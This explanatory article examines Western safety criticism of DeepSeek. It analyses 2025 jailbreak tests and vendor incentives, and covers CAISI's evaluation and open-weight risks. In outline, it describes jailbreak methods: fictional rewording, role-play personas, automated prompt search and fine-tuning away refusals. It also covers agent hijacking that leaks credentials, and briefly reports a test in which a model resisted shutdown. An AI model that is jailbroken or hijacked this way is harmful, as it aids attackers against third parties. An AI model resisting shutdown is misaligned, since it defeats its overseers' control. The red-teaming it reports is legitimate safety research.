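# Western safety criticism of Chinese AI developers: the case of DeepSeek

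## What is DeepSeek, and why do its Western critics have so little hold on it?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou. It builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and publishes them for anyone to download. Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the algorithmic hedge fund High-Flyer, started the company in 2023 and still runs it. DeepSeek became famous outside China in January 2025. Since then Western security firms, safety researchers, rival laboratories and governments have criticised its models as unsafe, though they have not all meant the same thing by "unsafe".

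The company began as a side project of the hedge fund. Liang started buying Nvidia graphics processors by the thousand in 2021, before Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2025). In 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with a Chinese business outlet, he said he had set up a new company for his language models because they had no direct connection to finance. High-Flyer funded the new company. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered its V2 model at prices so low that ByteDance, Alibaba and other large Chinese companies cut theirs in response. V3 followed that December.

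On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 and was released under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, alter and resell it for free. A week later Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a single trading session. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) attributes the fall to R1. DeepSeek updated its V3 model through 2025 and released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) described V4 as the largest open-weight model to that date.

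### Open weights, refusals and guardrails

An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, and customers use those models through a website or an API, which lets other programs send requests to them.

Developers train chatbots to decline requests such as one for a methamphetamine recipe, which is called a refusal. A user who is refused might then ask for a scene in a novel where a chemist teaches an apprentice, and the model might write out the steps. Rewording a request to get past a refusal is a form of jailbreak. One early DeepSeek model reportedly gave out a methamphetamine recipe, as Singer (2025) noted in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. The company's own website may also have a guardrail,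 a separate filter that reads the answer and can block it before the user sees it. Such filters run on the company's servers, so people who download the weights don't get them.

Refusals are part of a model's weights because training put them there, but more training can remove them. *The problem with DeepSeek*, a December 2025 piece in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, described stripping protections from open-weight models as almost effortless. More training can also add refusals. Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 as DeepSeek-R1-Safe, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, reported that it blocked nearly 100% of threats across 14 common types, but that its success rate against jailbreaks was only a little over 40%. The "harmful" material it learned to refuse included politically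 sensitive content.

Openness also limits what critics can achieve even when a developer is willing to act. If a tester finds a flaw in a hosted model, the company can patch it for every customer at once. DeepSeek can patch its own website but not the copies other people already have, so a finding about R1 could at most improve the next model. The precedent Transformer cited was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator found after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Copies still circulate although the original was taken down.

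### How criticism presses an American laboratory

Criticism rarely changes a company's behavior through argument alone. Usually, a researcher publishes a finding, someone the company depends on reads it and can withhold something the company needs, and managers fix the fault to avoid that loss. If any of these steps is missing, the finding is unlikely to change what the company does.

Critics can most obviously influence a developer through its customers. A bank choosing between ChatGPT and Claude can have its security staff read the test reports and hold up the contract until the vendor fixes any problems. DeepSeek did have customers in early 2025. *The DeepSeek Thesis*, ChinaTalk's August 2026 essay on leaked minutes of a meeting between Liang and his investors, cites the company's own calculation that R1's API brought in US$562,027 on an average day, or roughly $200 million a year. But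 the wave of new adopters after R1 included many Chinese businesses and government offices, and those that ran their own copy paid DeepSeek nothing. Chinese buyers also had few alternatives. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank where Singer works, describe a home market that regulation and censorship shield from the main Western competitors. A report that R1 refuses less than GPT-4o is therefore of little use to a buyer in Shanghai, where GPT-4o is hardly on sale.

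Liang did not seem to care much about customers. In July 2024 he told a Chinese interviewer that poaching users was not his main purpose and that selling cloud services was not his goal. Most English readers know his views through ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of that interview. Chinese buyers and officials likewise depend on somebody to relay an American security firm's blog post in English. The language barrier is a weaker excuse for the engineers, who work in a field that publishes in English.

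Staff can press an American laboratory because they can leave for a competitor, sign an open letter or talk to a reporter, and because a bad reputation makes hiring harder. DeepSeek's researchers can leave too, but Liang said in an interview that the team behind V2 was entirely local, mostly fresh graduates and doctoral students from top universities, with nobody who had returned from overseas. Few of them would therefore have had personal ties to the Western circles debating AI safety. ChinaTalk noticed that the company's mission statement mentioned curiosity about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with human-level ability in all areas) but not safety. Liang also called open source a cultural act more than a commercial one and said it earned the company respect. This suggests that critics could have had some influence, since a developer that publishes for the respect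 of its peers has some reason to care what they think of its safety work.

Western critics could not press DeepSeek through outside investors in early 2025, because High-Flyer funded the company and Liang had no near-term plan to raise capital. He told an interviewer that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the American ban on shipments of advanced chips.

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026, and then on Liang's terms. He held nearly 90% of the company before that round and put in about $3 billion of the more than $7.4 billion himself, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most outsiders had to invest through a partnership that he manages, with no votes and a five-year lock-up. The exception was a Chinese state fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to a report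 that Reuters could not immediately verify, relayed in The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Some backers did press Liang for changes, but they wanted more ways to charge users.

By November 2026 a second funding round had cut his stake to 67.4% of a company worth about US$86 billion, with a stock-market listing possible in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports, citing registry filings, that Tencent and the battery maker CATL, which had backed the first round, also invested in the second, as did China Mobile and China Telecom. A listing might one day give shareholders a reason to ask about safety, but none of these investors is an obvious channel for Western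 criticism.

American legislators can summon an American executive, demand documents and pass laws that bind how the company tests its models, but with DeepSeek they could mostly only decide who in the United States may use it. By early 2025 Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had restricted the app, and NASA and the US Navy had told employees not to use it, according to *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. These restrictions keep the app off some phones but do not change the model's weights.

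The officials with authority over DeepSeek itself are in Beijing. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led on the 2023 rules for generative AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment's history, Chinese scholars and companies, including Baidu, persuaded it to soften the harshest clauses of the draft within three months. Its priority has been controlling content. A Chinese developer with limited time for safety work will presumably spend it first on what the regulator checks, which in early 2025 had more to do with political speech than with bioweapons.

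With the press, the difference is mostly one of habit. American laboratories brief reporters and have to answer awkward stories, partly because the customers and legislators already mentioned read them. Fortune's profile of Liang in January 2025 records that neither High-Flyer nor DeepSeek immediately responded to interview requests. The 2023 interview was his first in public after more than a decade in business. When he did speak at length to investors, in July 2026, the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours, if the leaked minutes are accurate. (A funding pitch is not where one would expect a founder to dwell on them.)

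That leaves the company's own promises, a subject on which critics could have said more than they generally did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had signed the Seoul Commitments of May 2024, under which developers set red lines, or levels of risk that must not be crossed, and say what they will do if they reach one. Anyone can criticize those companies if they break these commitments. DeepSeek had not signed. Being Chinese did not by itself prevent it from doing so, since Zhipu, another Chinese company, had signed.

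But in December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies did sign a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer found the two texts similar and in places identical. In both, companies promise to red-team their models, which means having testers deliberately attack them to find severe threats, and to be open about what the models can do. The Chinese text lacks the other's focus on red lines, but it does cover safety measures for open-source releases, which is what critics complained about. The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the pledge, so Chinese officials were best placed to remind DeepSeek of it.

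DeepSeek says in an account of its training methods that it adds specialised safety data late in training, assesses its models for safety and conducts red-team tests. The account gives no results, and the tests have not been published, so outsiders cannot check them. In December 2026 the company went further and published conditions for releasing its strongest models, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reported.

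### Who the critics are, and what each wants

Security vendors were among the first critics of DeepSeek. Cisco reported in early 2025 that R1 had blocked none of the harmful prompts in its tests. Firms like Cisco, Check Point and SecurityScorecard sell protection to companies, and their reports also serve as advertising. The results may still be sound, but the reports are written for corporate buyers, who can act on them by buying a filter or choosing another model, neither of which requires DeepSeek to do anything.

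Safety advocates want DeepSeek itself to behave differently. In December 2025, Shakeel Hashim complained in Transformer that the documentation for a new model, V3.2, mentioned no safety testing before release. He allowed that DeepSeek might have tested in private and that V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous, but he worried about a later, dangerous model that nobody could withdraw after release. He also thought DeepSeek's silence would strengthen the case for tighter export controls and for American companies to race, and he plainly did not welcome a race.

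Rival laboratories have a commercial stake, and sometimes a scientific one as well. The Israeli news site ynet reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using thousands of fake accounts to hold millions of conversations with its Claude model. Anthropic said DeepSeek was doing this for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and it wants the practice to stop. Its researchers had also found that R1 concealed the real factors behind its answers more often than not, and that safety finding would matter whoever published it.

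Governments have mostly worried about where user data goes. Data protection authorities were prominent in the wave of scrutiny that Christakis and Raj describe, and security agencies feared that Chinese law would give Beijing access to what users type. The CSIS analysts asked Washington to ban DeepSeek under the law that Congress had passed against TikTok. A ban would satisfy them but would not meet Hashim's demands. DeepSeek could give him much of what he asked for by publishing thorough tests for bioweapons risk, but that would give a privacy regulator in Rome no reason to change its mind.

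### Who might be listening

Whether criticism of DeepSeek works therefore depends on who hears it. Only the developer can change how it trains and tests a model and whether it publishes the weights. Users can do less, but they can immediately delete the app or, if they are programmers with the weights, put a filter around the model. There are a great many such users. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), starts from the worldwide spread of Chinese open-weight models.

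Companies known as hosts run copies of DeepSeek's weights on their own servers and sell access. Many hosts are Western, so Western customers and legislators have influence over them that they lack over DeepSeek. A host can add guardrails or drop the model. Western governments also control their own devices and purchasing, and the US government controls chip exports, the one constraint Liang complained about.

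Western critics address Chinese institutions least often. These include the Cyberspace Administration; TC260, the standards committee that wrote the detailed requirements under the 2023 rules; the bodies behind the 2024 pledge; and a small number of safety specialists. In a 2026 test commissioned by DeepSeek, one of these specialists, the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, looked for signs that V4 Pro might escape human control and reported some instances of the model resisting shutdown.

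## What did the safety tests of early 2025 show?

The best-known test of R1's safety appeared on Cisco's security blog on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the model's release. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before, reported that R1 had answered every harmful request they put to it.

The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 things a chatbot should refuse to do. Its seven categories include chemical weapons, cybercrime, harassment and copyright violation, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. The researchers drew 50 requests at random and ran an automated jailbreaking algorithm, which searches for wording that gets each request past a model's refusals. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices,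 to 0 to make the results reproducible. Software checked whether the model had refused, and people verified the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

Cisco's test measured the attack success rate, the share of the 50 requests for which the program found a working jailbreak. Such a program can reword a request and try again, and Cisco's post gives no limit on the number of tries. R1's score of 100% therefore means that some wording got through for each request. R1 might still have refused many of the requests if someone had asked directly.

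Cisco ran the same attack on five other models. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* gives the rates for four of them, and Capacity gives the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ITPro misprinted as 26%. With 50 requests per model, the percentages convert into whole numbers of requests:

| Model | Developer | Requests answered, of 50 | Attack success rate | p-value against R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
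| R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% | 0.012 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 | 64% | below 0.001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% | below 0.001 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% | below 0.001 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test. Each is the probability that two models equally easy to jailbreak would show a gap at least this wide by chance.

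### How much 50 requests can show

R1 resisted none of the 50 HarmBench requests in the test, which is a poor record even allowing for the small sample. If it could resist this attack on 6% of HarmBench requests, the chance of it resisting none in a random sample of 50 would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that its true rate of resistance was below 5.8% (1 − 0.05^(1/50)).

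Llama resisted only two requests, too few to distinguish it from R1. If both models were equally weak and exactly two of the 100 attacks on them failed, the same model would have resisted both about half the time. A matched-pairs test, which assumes that both models faced the same 50 requests, also gives a probability of 0.5. At Llama's 4% rate of resistance, Cisco would have needed about 150 requests to tell the two apart. HarmBench had 400, and cost was hardly an obstacle to using more of them. But the difference between failing 96% of the time and failing 100% of the time would matter little to a buyer choosing between the models.

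The gap between R1 and o1-preview, 50 against 13, is far too wide to be due to chance. GPT-4o falls in between. The p-value for its difference from R1 is 0.012, which looks convincing alone but less so as one of five such comparisons. Claude and o1-preview were only five requests apart, so the test cannot rank those two either.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning (training by reward) and reasoning in writing, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". ITPro pointed out that no direct evidence linked the methods to the result. Cisco's own results also weaken the idea, because the model that resisted best, o1-preview, is a reasoning model too, and Llama, which is not, did almost as badly as R1. A simpler guess is that DeepSeek put little work into training the model to refuse harmful requests, but the test cannot confirm that.

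It is also unclear exactly what Cisco compared. Attacks on o1-preview had to go through OpenAI's service and any filters OpenAI had placed there, and Cisco credited o1's resistance to "model guardrails". R1's weights come with no such filters, and Cisco's post does not say where the tested copy was running. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that conclusions about which system is safer often rest on attack success rates that are not comparable or do not measure what they are supposed to. Cisco did apply the same attack to all six models, which makes its table better evidence than a comparison between different firms' tests.

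### How Meta's result got lost

Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model, failed almost as completely as R1, resisting only two of 50 requests. Few readers of the coverage would have learned this. Cisco's post set the tone by describing R1's score as a stark contrast with other leading models, which had shown "at least partial resistance". The text of the post named only o1 as a contrast, and the other models' results appeared only in a chart. One reader commented under the post that the chart clearly showed Llama and GPT-4o not doing much better than R1.

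Fortune's *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) compared R1's rate with o1-preview's 26% and did not mention Llama. SecurityWeek correctly reported that only R1 had a 100% rate and that the other models, apart from o1, ranged from 36% to 96%, but it did not name the model that scored 96%. Futurism's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, by Tangermann, gave Llama's figure near the end. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* also gave it, but still called R1 the least secure mainstream model to have undergone this type of testing.

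These headlines were accurate but misleading. The wide gap in the data was between the three weakest models, two of them American, and the rest, but "only model to fail every test" suggests a gap between DeepSeek and everyone else. One trade outlet, CX Today, reported that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama and GPT-4o, although its headline, *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”*, did not indicate this.

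Other outlets made plain mistakes. Wccftech credited the 50 tests to a different firm, Adversa AI. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributed the 86% to a nonexistent model, "GPT 1.5 Pro".

The lost result mattered because a story about two open-weight models that resisted almost nothing could have put pressure on Meta, which has the Western customers, staff and legislators that DeepSeek mostly lacks. Fortune asked DeepSeek for comment and got no immediate reply.

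### The other firms' tests

Several more security firms tested DeepSeek's models in the same two weeks. KELA's *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025) appeared on 27 January, the day Nvidia's shares fell. KELA, a threat intelligence company, got R1 to write data-stealing malware and give instructions for explosives, partly by telling the model to play a character without scruples. It gave worked examples but no success rate. The role-play trick dated from early 2023, and OpenAI had since blocked it in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, at least in its original wording. This may be the most damaging finding of the period because it suggests neglect, since DeepSeek had had about two years to train its model against publicly known attacks.

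KELA also noted that R1 shows users its reasoning, while o1-preview hid its own, and argued that attackers could use the visible reasoning to find weak spots. In another of KELA's examples, R1 produced a table of private details about senior OpenAI employees. KELA counted this as a privacy violation, though it acknowledged that the details appeared to be false.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, ran three multi-step jailbreaks across seven scenarios, such as phishing emails and code that records keystrokes. All three worked. But the company's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* states that the examples came from a distilled model, not R1 itself. The company said it had no reason to think the web version would behave differently. It tested no other developer's model, and it chose these jailbreaks because they had already worked elsewhere. Computer Weekly's *AI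 jailbreaking techniques prove highly effective against DeepSeek* attributed the result to DeepSeek's "platform" and did not mention the distilled model.

The firm that sold its findings hardest was probably Enkrypt AI, a Boston company whose platform detects and blocks AI threats. Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) covered five kinds of output and compared R1 with GPT-4o, o1 and the older Claude 3 Opus:

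| Kind of output | Attacks that succeeded on R1 | R1 compared with other models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content (crime, weapons, drugs) | 45% | 11 times o1, 6 times Claude 3 Opus, 2.5 times GPT-4o |
| Insecure or malicious code | 78% | 4.5 times o1, 2.5 times Claude 3 Opus, 1.25 times GPT-4o |
| Biased content | 83% | 3 times Claude 3 Opus, similar to GPT-4o and o1 |
| Toxic language | 6.68% | 4.5 times GPT-4o, 2.5 times o1 |
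| "CBRN" content | 13% | 3.5 times o1 and Claude 3 Opus, 2 times GPT-4o |

The report does not give the number of prompts behind any of these percentages, so readers cannot calculate the margins of error. The ratios also depend heavily on which model R1 is compared with. R1's 45% rate on harmful content is eleven times o1's rate of about 4%, but only about 2.5 times GPT-4o's, which works out at about 18%. The company led its press release with the elevenfold comparison. It also announced that R1 was three times more biased than Claude 3 Opus, but left out that GPT-4o and o1 were about as biased as R1.

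Enkrypt AI's label "CBRN" is misleading. The company's release spelled it out as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its test asked the model about chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. One answer that the company called a clear biosecurity threat explained how a chemical agent from the First World War damages DNA. Toxicology textbooks cover this, and the explanation does not tell anyone how to make the agent.

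The general press broadened the findings. TechRadar turned "eleven times o1" into the headline *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots*. BGR's *DeepSeek R1 Can Generate More Harmful Content Than Other AI, Study Finds* generalized from one model to Chinese AI, describing it as more likely to generate harmful content and therefore more dangerous.

Adversa AI's *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* (2025), published on 4 February, did set out to compare countries. Adversa, another AI security firm, tried four jailbreaks on seven models. In its results table, o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all four. R1, Kimi 1.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Google's Gemini Flash 2 Thinking failed all four, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max failed three. Adversa excused Google because its model was experimental and not yet part of the Gemini app, and concluded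 that new Chinese reasoning models might not have had the same safety refinement as American ones. The test is weak evidence for a difference between countries, because it used only four attacks per model and an American model tied for last. For two of the four attacks, the article's text and table also give different counts of the models that failed.

Results for DeepSeek ranged from 6.68%, on Enkrypt's toxic language test, to 100%, depending on the firm and the test. *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025), from the security company Qualys, reported a figure in between. These percentages cannot be averaged or ranked, because the firms used different requests, attacks and definitions of success. The firms agreed, however, that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak compared with the best American models at the time.

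### Anthropic's bioweapons test

On 5 February, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, discussed DeepSeek in an interview with Schneider (2025) in *ChinaTalk*. Anthropic routinely tests various companies' models, and one of its tests concerns rare information about biological weapons. Amodei said DeepSeek had done "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", as quoted in Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was ‘the worst’*, and that it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing the information.

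This test comes closer to measuring catastrophic risk than anything in HarmBench, because it covers information that is hard to find. But outsiders can't check the result. According to All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance*, Amodei did not specify which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested or how the test worked, and neither company answered TechCrunch's requests for comment. His account is also hard to reconcile with Enkrypt's 13%. Perhaps the two tests asked very different questions, or perhaps R1 answered freely in both and Enkrypt judged most of its answers harmless.

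Amodei was more measured about the danger itself. According to Muchai's summary in *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was ‘the worst’*, he thought such output could be dangerous in the near future. When Schneider asked him about open-weight releases in the same interview, he answered that a model that is not very powerful is "not concerning either way". He also said that nobody yet had a truly convincing demonstration that AI systems threatened civilisation. His complaint was mainly that a developer that releases a weak model with no blocks may release a strong one the same way. He said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

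Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei used the interview to argue for tighter export controls on chips, but neither fact makes the test result false. The result would have been far more useful to everyone, including DeepSeek's engineers, if Anthropic had published the method with the dangerous details removed.

### From a jailbreak to actual harm

Attack success rates measure only how often a model complies with harmful requests. For a chatbot to help someone hurt people, its answer must also be correct and better than what a search engine would turn up, and the person must then carry it out. Cisco counted a request as a success when R1 gave an affirmative answer, so a confident but useless recipe could pass. Palo Alto conceded that instructions for firebombs and keystroke loggers are easy to find online, but argued that a chatbot can lower the barrier by putting them together in usable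 form. That is plausible, but measuring it would take an experiment comparing people who use the model with people who use only the web, and neither Cisco nor Enkrypt ran one.

The overall rates are also hard to interpret because HarmBench mixes different kinds of requests. A successful attack that gets a model to reproduce copyrighted text counts the same as one that gets help with a chemical weapon. An average of 100% means the attacks succeeded in every category, but a lower average can hide a category in which the model is weak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall rate was 36%, but its rate on cybercrime was 87.5%, according to ITPro, nearly as high as R1's. Seven successes in eight requests would give that rate.

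When a model's weights are public, a determined attacker can also retrain it to remove its refusals. In early February, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the safety research group FAR.AI, described R1's protections as "illusory and easily removed". It reported the same of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, whose developers let customers retrain them through a paid service. If so, better refusals in R1 would have stopped casual users but done little against a competent group with a few computers.

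Refusals matter more to businesses. DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice-president whom Tangermann quoted from Wired, said that jailbreaks become a big deal when companies build models into important systems, because the jailbreaks increase liability and business risk. A bank whose customer assistant can be talked into writing threats has a problem even if nobody is hurt. This is a reasonable concern about products, but much of the coverage did not separate it from concerns about bombs and toxins.

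The ranking of models can also change with the kind of attack. In 2026, Cisco tested 15 closed models with single requests and with attacks that continue over several messages, and the two methods ranked the models differently (SiliconANGLE, 2026). One version of xAI's Grok failed 34.2% of the time against single requests and 88.3% against the longer attacks. Cisco's 2025 ranking came from a single algorithm, so another attack might have reordered the middle of the table. R1 would probably have stayed near the bottom, since other firms broke it with other methods. Pelrine reported in *Security Stress Test* that FAR.AI's attacks on V4 Pro in 2026 still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

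### What the testers were selling

Most of the security firms promoted their own products in their reports. Cisco closed its summary by recommending third-party guardrails, and said its test used a methodology similar to that of its AI Defense product. Enkrypt recommended guardrails and continuous monitoring, both of which it offers. KELA ended its report by offering a free trial, and Adversa ended its report by inviting readers to book a demonstration.

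Vendors that sell guardrails have a reason to find models vulnerable, but little reason to single out a Chinese one. They could have used Llama's 96% to sell guardrails just as well. DeepSeek was getting a lot of attention in the last week of January, and the vendors' commercial interest seems to have affected the timing and the choice of headline figure more than the measurements. The finding that R1 was easy to jailbreak also doesn't depend on the vendors' tests, since Murphy and colleagues, who had no such product to promote, reached a similar conclusion. Later in 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, published its own evaluation.

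The clearest sign of the vendors' interest is whom they told about their findings. Palo Alto said it had shared its results with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that use such information to protect their customers. Cisco's post does not mention contacting DeepSeek. According to Meyer (2025), in *China’s DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation*, the cloud security company Wiz did contact DeepSeek that same week about a database of chat histories and internal data that DeepSeek had left open to the public, and DeepSeek closed it.

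## Which complaints about DeepSeek concern catastrophic risk, and which concern data, censorship or rivalry?

Leaving aside commercial rivalry, critics have made about eight separate complaints against DeepSeek. Only three concern catastrophic risk, meaning mass deaths or AI systems that nobody can stop: weak refusals, dangerous capabilities and loss of control. The open database that Wiz reported and the jailbreaks that Cisco ran were both covered in the news as security failings, but they harm different people. The database exposed DeepSeek's own users, while a jailbreak does little harm to the person typing it but could do a great deal to whoever that person wants to attack.

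### Who gets hurt, and how

DeepSeek's app sends users' prompts to servers in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to help the intelligence services. Remler (2026) adds in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that no independent court can hear an appeal against a request for such help. The victim would be the user, or the user's employer if the prompt contained a contract or source code. CSIS relied heavily on this complaint in arguing for a ban, but gave no example of an official reading anyone's prompts.

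Poor security at DeepSeek harms the same users, but anyone could steal their data. CSIS cited SecurityScorecard's finding of weak encryption and possible flaws that would let an attacker send commands to a database. A careless company in any country could make these mistakes, and DeepSeek can fix them on its own servers.

Complaints about political censorship concern the model's answers. Chinese rules require AI services to reflect "core socialist values", so developers filter their training data and reward approved replies, according to Remler. A reader who asks about the Tiananmen Square massacre may get a denial or a distortion and take it for a neutral summary. Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that R1 also distorted facts about Estonia.

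Insecure code can hurt people who may never have heard of DeepSeek. For example, a programmer might ask the model for a login page and not notice that the page it writes lets strangers in, which would put the people whose passwords the site stores at risk.

Agent hijacking is a newer problem. An agent is a model that takes actions for somebody, such as reading email or running code. NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI) defines hijacking as an attack in which someone hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent carries them out. The victim is the user, who in a jailbreak would be the attacker.

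Weak refusals let an attacker get help from a model, and the model's dangerous capabilities determine how useful that help is. R1 scored 38.6% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, against a human average of 22.6%, and Remler interprets this as showing that R1 outperforms trained virologists at tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. But a written test doesn't show that a novice could grow a virus with R1's help. On CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, R1 could handle common security tests but needed human guidance for complicated attacks.

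Loss of control means that a model pursues something its operators don't want and resists correction. It could harm everyone, yet DeepSeek's Western critics have said least about it. Remler mostly sets it aside because it may not be unique to Chinese systems. DeepSeek itself commissioned the best-known test of one of its models for this risk, from Concordia AI in 2026.

The complaints about rivalry concern DeepSeek's prices, its market share and how close it has come to the American laboratories. Here it is American companies or American power that would be harmed, and the complaints would apply even if DeepSeek's models were perfectly safe.

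### What changes when someone else runs the model

Most of these complaints depend on who is running the model. Some disappear when the weights leave DeepSeek's servers, and others get worse.

| Complaint | DeepSeek's own app or API | Weights hosted by a Western cloud | Weights run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data held in China | Applies | Gone; the host holds the data | Gone |
| Poor security at DeepSeek | Applies | Gone; the host's security matters | Gone; the user's own security matters |
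| Censorship and propaganda | Applies, plus any filter on the service | Trained-in part remains | Trained-in part remains unless someone retrains the model |
| Insecure code | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Agent hijacking | Applies | Applies; the host can add filters | Applies; the user must limit what the agent can touch |
| Weak refusals | Applies; DeepSeek can filter answers and close accounts | Applies; the host can do the same | Worse; nobody filters or watches, and users can remove refusals |
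| Dangerous capabilities | DeepSeek can cut a user off | The host can cut a user off | Nobody can cut a user off |
| Loss of control | DeepSeek can shut its service down | The host can shut its service down | Nobody can shut down every copy |

Critics of DeepSeek's data practices therefore have an easy remedy, which is to run the model on their own machines. Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored open models, told readers to do this with a network monitor open and check that no data left the machine. He was right about that, but the monitor would not reveal censorship. Remler cites research in which DeepSeek's V3 kept to the Chinese Communist Party's line on Taiwan and Tiananmen even when Microsoft's Azure cloud served it.

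Misuse is harder to stop when people run a model locally, because they can train away its refusals and nobody monitors their use. Anthropic could document a largely automated hacking campaign by a likely Chinese group because the group was using Anthropic's system. Remler argues that if the group had run a Chinese model locally, American defenders could not have tracked the model's output or cut it off.

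### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

Eight months after R1's release, the American government published an evaluation that covered nearly all of these complaints. According to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, dated 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other federal agencies.

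| What CAISI measured | Result | Complaint it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1 | Rivalry; dangerous capabilities |
| Cost at similar performance | One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 | Rivalry |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times likelier than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions | Agent hijacking |
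| Overtly malicious requests, with a common jailbreak | R1-0528 answered 94%, the American models 8% | Weak refusals |
| Misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many | Censorship |
| Downloads since January 2025 | Up nearly 1,000% for DeepSeek's models | Rivalry |

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so its results describe the model, not the app. Filters on the makers' own services may have helped GPT-5 and Opus 4, as with o1-preview in Cisco's test.

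The hijacking result is the most useful to a business. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials. According to Ticong, R1 tried to send out two-factor codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the other two did worse than the headline figures.

Ticong reported that V3.1 repeated misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for the American models. "Four times as many" therefore looks closer to the Chinese-language gap than to the English one, which was about double. The rate also varied widely between versions. Remler reported that the original R1 scored 0.9% in English, below the American models' 1.4% to 3.6%, while R1-0528 scored 15.9%. In Chinese, the score rose from 9.3% to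 25.7%.

Remler concludes that Chinese models grow more ideological with each generation, but V3.1 came out after R1-0528 and scored lower. In December 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still ranked R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Censorship in these models mainly affects people who write in Chinese, and they were mostly not the victims Western critics had in mind.

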